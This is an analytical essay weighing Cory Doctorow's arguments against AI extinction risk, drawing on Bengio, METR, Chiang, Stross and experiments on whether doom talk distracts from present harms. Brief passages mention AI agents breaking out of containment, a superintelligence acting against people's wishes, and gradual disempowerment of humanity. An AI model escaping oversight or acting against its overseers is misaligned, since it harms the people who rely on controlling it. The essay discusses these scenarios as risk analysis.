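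These proofs refute part of what Doctorow wrote in 2023. He called autocomplete "profoundly conservative" and said that, given something new, it offers the "statistically median" continuation. But one of the questions had been open for more than forty years, so it had no median answer. The best-known plan for answering it also relied on algebraic geometry, and Anthropic's proof uses essentially none.

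Doctorow's blacksmith analogy helps explain why this happened in mathematics first. Anthropic's proof is written in a form that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, can verify. A developer with such a checker can discard failed proofs, like the blacksmith's bad pistons, with almost no effort and keep the one that works. The unreliability that Doctorow saw in machine learning may remain, but it does little harm where a computer can check the results.

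Many tasks have no such inspector. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

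Scoring arguments is fairly close to what Salganik wanted from ChatGPT, so his doubts still partly apply. But he had asked only that it improve an expert's review, which a model can do even if it is worse than the expert. The results on judgment also matter for how fast AI might improve itself. Earlier in November, METR had estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. However, research includes choosing which questions to pursue, and developers find it hard to use reinforcement learning where success is slow to confirm.

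Even in mathematics the models have limits. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, welcomed 722 manuscripts in which OpenAI's AI settled 372 major open problems, but pointed out that it had solved under 10% of the problems it received. He doesn't expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every puzzle whose solution it can quickly check. He thinks that problem needs techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He failed to imagine that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

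None of this establishes extinction risk. Proving theorems doesn't in itself endanger anyone. For AI to destroy humanity, it would also have to be good at the strategy and judgment METR finds it weak at, it would have to act against people's wishes, and people would have to fail to stop it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved the great open problems. He thinks that time has come, and he has no patience with skeptics who pick a new test whenever AI passes the old one. Escape from containment bears more directly on extinction risk than mathematics does.

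This charge doesn't quite apply to Doctorow, because his test has barely changed since 2020. But the test requires comprehension and consciousness, and he can describe any performance as a good imitation of them. His argument would be stronger if he named something he expects AI to remain unable to do.

### Bengio and Pascal's wager

When Doctorow debated Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in April 2026, they disagreed about how to act while the danger is uncertain. By Doctorow's account, Bengio was very certain that AI would soon become "superhuman", and said several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. Bengio's project, Lawzero, aims for an international consortium that would build AI as a public good, open to inspection. Doctorow replied only in a post he wrote afterwards, where he compares Bengio's argument for precautions to Pascal's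 wager.

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that a rational person should try to believe in God, because a believer gives up only a few pleasures and gains eternity in heaven if God exists. Let p be the probability that God exists and c the value of those pleasures. The expected gain from believing is then p × ∞ − c, which is infinite for any p above zero, even one in a trillion. The wager is suspect because it works however small p is. A stranger could use the same reasoning to get your wallet by promising you an infinite reward. And if there might be a god who sends believers to hell, believing also risks an infinite loss, so the wager no longer gives a reason to choose either way.

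Doctorow leaves the old objections for "smarter people" to make and adds his own question, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says humanity has already burned more than $1.4 trillion trying to summon a god out of software, and none has appeared. Sam Altman wants another $2 trillion to $3 trillion. Elon Musk wants to take the planets apart to build a Dyson sphere, a shell that would capture all the sun's light to power AI. If one sun isn't enough, Doctorow asks, why stop at two thousand? AI's backers will never have a reason to stop if they can always blame failure on spending too little.

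This is a good question for AI investors, whose $1.4 trillion went into building AI. Bengio, though, is asking for precautions in case the builders succeed. If superintelligence never arrives, the investors will have lost their money and the precautions will have been unnecessary. Some precautions, such as slowing down, would have saved part of the $1.4 trillion. Doctorow has a better case against LawZero, since it would also build AI and could keep asking for funds indefinitely.

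Someone who wants precautions should still be able to say when they would drop them. The lack of a fire doesn't mean a homeowner was wrong to buy insurance, and it is no reason to cancel the policy. But she might buy less cover after replacing a thatched roof with slate. Likewise, if METR's time horizons stopped growing for several years despite heavy spending, that would be a reason to worry less about AI, but so far they have kept growing.

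The comparison with Pascal also fails because the stakes in Bengio's argument are enormous but finite, so the probability matters. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Anyone could safely ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance, which means less than a hundredth of one expected death. A 1% risk is not negligible in ordinary life. Most homeowners insure against fire, even though the chance that a given house will catch fire this year is well below 1%.

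Nobody has measured the risk of extinction at 1%, and Doctorow would surely put it lower. But someone could reach 1% without being very alarmed. They might see a one-in-five chance that companies build a superintelligence in the coming decades, a one-in-five chance that it would then act against humanity, and a one-in-four chance that people would fail to stop it, which multiply to 1%. To get down to one in a million, Doctorow would need to put each of the three at about one in a hundred. His argument about horses and blacksmiths addresses only whether anyone will build such a machine. If it persuaded you to put that chance at one in a hundred and you left the other two alone, the risk would still be one in 2,000, or four million expected deaths. He can still dispute the other two numbers, but he would have to argue about how such machines would behave and whether people could control them.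 Calling the argument Pascal's wager isn't enough.

A 1% risk of extinction justifies a precaution only if the precaution lowers the risk by enough, and some precautions may raise it. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent years warning about superintelligence and also introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major investor. A public consortium that set out to build safe AI might similarly speed up the race it hoped to control. Doctorow doesn't raise this objection, though it would have been stronger than his question about losing, because it applies to the precautions themselves and holds even if Bengio is right about the danger. He ends by offering to work with Bengio on other public digital goods first.

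## The present harms Doctorow wants discussed instead

Doctorow's offer to Bengio reflects a ranking of dangers he set out in his November 2023 post on the supposed fight between two movements at OpenAI. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many fear superintelligence. Effective accelerationists want companies to build it as fast as possible. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that both movements assume an immensely powerful AI is coming soon. She wrote that people who are convinced AI might soon turn them into paperclips or cure every disease can easily be distracted from "ghost labor, algorithmic bias, and erosion of the rights of artists". Ghost labor is the badly paid human work, such as labelling data, that AI companies keep out of sight. White thought the distraction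 very convenient for anyone who profits from AI.

Doctorow wrote on Pluralistic that on a graph of all positions on AI, the two movements would be at the same spot, and the people who worry about the harm AI does now would be about a million miles away. He sides with the latter group, which includes the linguist Emily Bender.

How far apart the groups are on the graph depends on what it measures. The two movements agree that superintelligence is coming, but disagree about whether anyone should restrain the companies building it. According to White, the investor Marc Andreessen, a leading accelerationist, complains about people who would constrain technology for the sake of ethics, safety or sustainability, and thinks those who want guardrails are no better than murderers. Bender and Eliezer Yudkowsky both think the companies should be restrained.

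### Claims, voices and reverse centaurs

Doctorow's examples of present harm include the software that the health insurer Cigna uses to deny claims, which he learned about from ProPublica. He groups it with other "decision support" systems that companies buy to automate judgments about people, and he worries that they are biased, opaque and incompetent. The harm comes from the insurer's power over its customers, so a patient can be left to pay for her own operation even though the software that denied her claim isn't intelligent.

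His voice actor example is different, because it involves software that works. In March 2023 he wrote on Pluralistic that games companies were making actors begin each recording session by granting "irrevocable permission to train an AI with my voice". That permission is only worth demanding if software can imitate an actor well enough to replace her. No law firmly established a copyright in a voice, so the actors were signing away a right they might not have. Doctorow thought the companies were betting that legislators would later create the right to protect artists, and that the companies could then use it to fire them. He would prefer rights that artists hold collectively and can't sign away. He also likes the US Copyright Office's position that machine-made works get no copyright, since a company that wanted to own its products would then have to hire people.

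Doctorow calls the wider pattern the "reverse centaur," a term he takes from automation theory. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow (2025) defines a centaur as a person whom a machine assists, and a reverse centaur as a machine that a person assists. He uses the distinction to explain why some people find working with AI hellish while others love it. In a passage that Solove (2026) quotes in *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI*, he bets that the unhappy users had AI imposed on them and the happy ones chose when to use it. This can't be the whole explanation, since people can also freely choose a bad tool, but it does direct attention to who made the choice.

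Radiology shows how the arrangement might work. In the sales pitch that Doctorow imagines, as Miessler quotes it, a hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year and pays half of that to the AI company. The remaining radiologists sign the diagnoses and are at fault if the AI misses a tumour. Doctorow concludes that their real job is "to take the blame for the AI's mistakes". Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, compares this to the software industry, where he has seen bosses hire one person to answer for the work of cheap offshore developers. Doctorow adds in his book that people get worse at checking a machine the longer they rely on it. He cites a *Lancet* study of endoscopists whose own skill declined after they routinely used AI to read colonoscopies.

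Doctorow doesn't object to the technology itself. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a small non-profit he donates to, used a large language model on the wrongful-conviction files of Innocence Project New Orleans. The model extracted the names of police officers and each officer's role in a conviction. Doctorow calls this a key step towards freeing innocent people from prison. An insurer could use much the same software to search patients' records for reasons not to pay. Doctorow judges a system by whether the people running it treat the people in the files as human beings or as instruments.

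### The bubble as a harm

Doctorow counts the AI bubble itself as a harm. Doctorow (2025), in *The real (economic) AI apocalypse is nigh*, recalls a Cornell student asking whether he really meant that a third of the stock market was tied up in seven AI companies that could never be profitable and would take the whole economy down with them. He said yes. He compares the bubble to a swindle in which insiders talk up a share and then sell it. In 2017 an iced tea maker renamed itself Long Blockchain Corp. and its shares soared, although it never did anything with blockchains. It later settled with the US financial regulator over fraudulent statements to investors.

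In his post about Bengio on mostlysignssomeportents, Doctorow describes what he thinks would follow a crash. The seven companies would go bankrupt, and the chatbots that replaced fired workers and did their jobs badly would go away. By then the workers would have retrained or retired, leaving nobody who knows how to do the work. Governments would respond by cutting spending, which would drive people towards fascism. He told Salon that the cuts are a political choice, and that cutting public spending just as private spending collapses is "psychotic".

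Some of this is too strong. Microsoft and Alphabet, two of the largest technology companies in the stock index, make large profits from older businesses, so a collapse in AI spending could wipe out a lot of people's savings without bankrupting the companies. Doctorow also expects open-source models that run on ordinary hardware to survive the crash. If they do, employers could keep using them in place of the people they fired, and the jobs might not come back. A crash also wouldn't show that the technology was useless. Britain's railways kept running after investors lost fortunes on them in the 1840s.

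### Corporations as slow AI

Doctorow took his picture of corporations as artificial lifeforms partly from two other science-fiction writers, who both set it out in December 2017.

Stross (2017) told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are "very old, very slow AIs". He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns everything it can reach into them. A corporation may exist to sell cars or beer, but without revenue it will go bust or fall to a larger rival, so in practice revenue becomes its goal. It can replace its employees, even its chief executive, much as a body replaces cells. Regulators are supposed to keep corporations in check, but they often come from the industry they oversee, and their rules can arrive years too late.

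*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the planet in strawberry fields because someone told it to pick strawberries. Chiang found it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether this was a good idea. Then he realised that corporations never do either. Their leaders can, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it. He concluded that when technology executives imagine superintelligence, they imagine their own companies.

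Doctorow uses this to explain why executives are afraid. Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017), his write-up of Stross's talk, describes them as projecting onto computers their fear of businesses they only nominally run. In 2023 he imagined a rich man who finds he is the company's sock puppet on some days and its golem on others. He is harsher in *Machina economicus*, where he describes executives as collaborators who are paid handsomely for helping an alien invader.

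This explanation is hard to reconcile with the claim that warnings are marketing. Chiang considered that claim and rejected it, pointing out that Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI even though he had a great deal to gain from drawing attention to a distant threat. Chiang thought the doomsayers' fears were probably genuine. Projection also can't explain why Bengio is afraid, since he made his name as a scientist and not by running a technology giant.

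The comparison with corporations may be a reason to fear AI. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander agrees with Chiang that corporations and AI are alike, but sees both as examples of a more general process that pursues one measure and ignores everything else people value. Evolution does this with reproduction, and politics with electability. AI could be another such process that is harder to control. Stross partly concedes this, saying that the checks on corporations would work even worse against "true AIs", which would change too fast for the law to keep up.

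Bengio wants an international public project to build safe AI. Because of his view of corporations, Doctorow proposes that they first build other international public goods, such as open and auditable replacements for the American software that other countries depend on. He points out that Donald Trump could have John Deere switch off a country's tractors, or have Denmark cut off from Office, iOS and Android. Doctorow argues that once people have beaten the corporations, those trying to "summon the evil god" may no longer have the means. If they still do, he promises to help Bengio fight it.

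The offer is generous if superintelligence is a long way off. But Bengio thinks it is close, and nobody expects to defeat the limited liability corporation by 2030. A free replacement for Office also wouldn't help anyone determine whether a new AI model was safe. Bengio could reasonably accept the help without agreeing to wait.

### Whether extinction warnings distract people

White and Doctorow both assume that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors made the same complaint in 2023. Extinction risk had reached the White House and Downing Street that year, and Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

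Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned each person to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI destroying humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

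The doom headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't reliably lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

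One result did favour the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who read about doom rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They repeated the measurement in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, well within chance. With a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, that estimate is compatible with a fall of up to about 0.2. A plain average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so if doom headlines do distract readers in this way, the effect is small.

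The experiments are weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. Everyone in the control group had already lived through 2023, when newspapers were full of AI doom, so Hoes and Gilardi were measuring the effect of five more headlines. Someone filling in a survey can also rate every danger nine out of ten, whereas a legislature that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend the same afternoon on insurance claims. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, therefore concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That open question matters most to White and Doctorow, who are mostly concerned with the public debate and the companies that benefit from it. But neither of them names a bill, a grant or an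 investigation that doom talk displaced. Fear of extinction may also make politicians pay more attention to AI in general, including its present harms.

### Whether his warnings about jobs are criti-hype

In 2021 Doctorow accused AI scientists of overpromising when they warned that their work would soon cause mass unemployment. He now warns about jobs himself, but for a different reason. In *AI can't do your job*, a March post about Musk's attempt to replace federal workers with chatbots, Doctorow (2025) argues that AI isn't up to the work, but that a good salesman can still persuade an employer to sack people and replace them with a chatbot. He adds elsewhere that bosses are easy to persuade because they hate paying workers.

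This clears him of criti-hype, since he denies the sellers' claim and blames the harm on people who believe it. But his denial also needs testing, because "your job" covers many jobs, and AI models now complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person several days. A programmer who loses her job to a system that can do most of it has suffered a harm that Doctorow's slogan rules out.

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer go further. They argue that calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool can't do what its sellers promise, and that almost all of the problems would remain if the hype vanished. They compare AI to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which captured their markets by being somewhat worse and much cheaper. They expect one licensed therapist to oversee ten chat windows at once, and people with a few weeks' training in prompting to do junior programmers' work for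 unskilled wages. Workers hear AI companies' claims as a threat, even if those claims may be advertising to investors.

Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an employee does work worth $90,000 a year and earns $60,000, which leaves the company $30,000. An AI system that does her job produces work worth only $50,000 but costs $5,000, which leaves $45,000. Her boss will replace her even if he knows the AI is worse, so no salesman has to fool him. To keep her job, she would have to accept a salary of $45,000, and her wages could fall that far even if the company never buys the software.

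Doctorow is closer to Blix and Glimmer than his slogan suggests. They argue that a surveillance system that flags the wrong people can still frighten everyone into silence, so its errors won't deter a government that wants silence. Doctorow similarly told Salon that AI is good at mass surveillance because the people who order it don't care whether it is done well. He has also said that armies use AI as an "accountability sink", something to blame for a bombing they would have carried out anyway. They disagree mainly about what happens next. Doctorow expects the replacements to fail and the bubble to burst. Blix and Glimmer expect many AI companies to go bankrupt while cheap, mediocre AI stays and keeps wages down. If they are right, exposing the salesman won't be enough, and workers will need bargaining power against software that is good enough.

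### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers who worry about extinction risk have moved towards Doctorow's concerns. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI already does could worsen other threats to humanity. Jan Kulveit and colleagues later described "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of their institutions without any machine seizing power. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, because each replacement saves money, those institutions will have less and less reason to serve people.

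Doctorow told Salon that bosses suspect they are in the back seat with a toy steering wheel, because everything carries on when they stay at home but stops when their workers do. He described AI as an attempt to wire the toy wheel into the car. In *Machina economicus*, he lists what used to stop technology companies from abusing their customers, including the threat that irreplaceable employees would resign. In Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), he says AI appeals to finance because a company no longer has to persuade the only pharmacologist who understands some narrow area to work for it, and can "just throw money at the problem".

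In each case, people have power because a company can't do without them. If AI can't do their jobs, they will get much of that power back when the chatbots fail, although many will suffer in the meantime. If it can, they may lose that power for good, and the corporations that Doctorow already considers a threat to the species will no longer depend on employees who might refuse an order. His fear of corporations would then also be a fear of what many researchers call existential risk, which includes the permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as its extinction. This disempowerment would require only software good enough to replace those employees, not a conscious machine or a sudden takeover.
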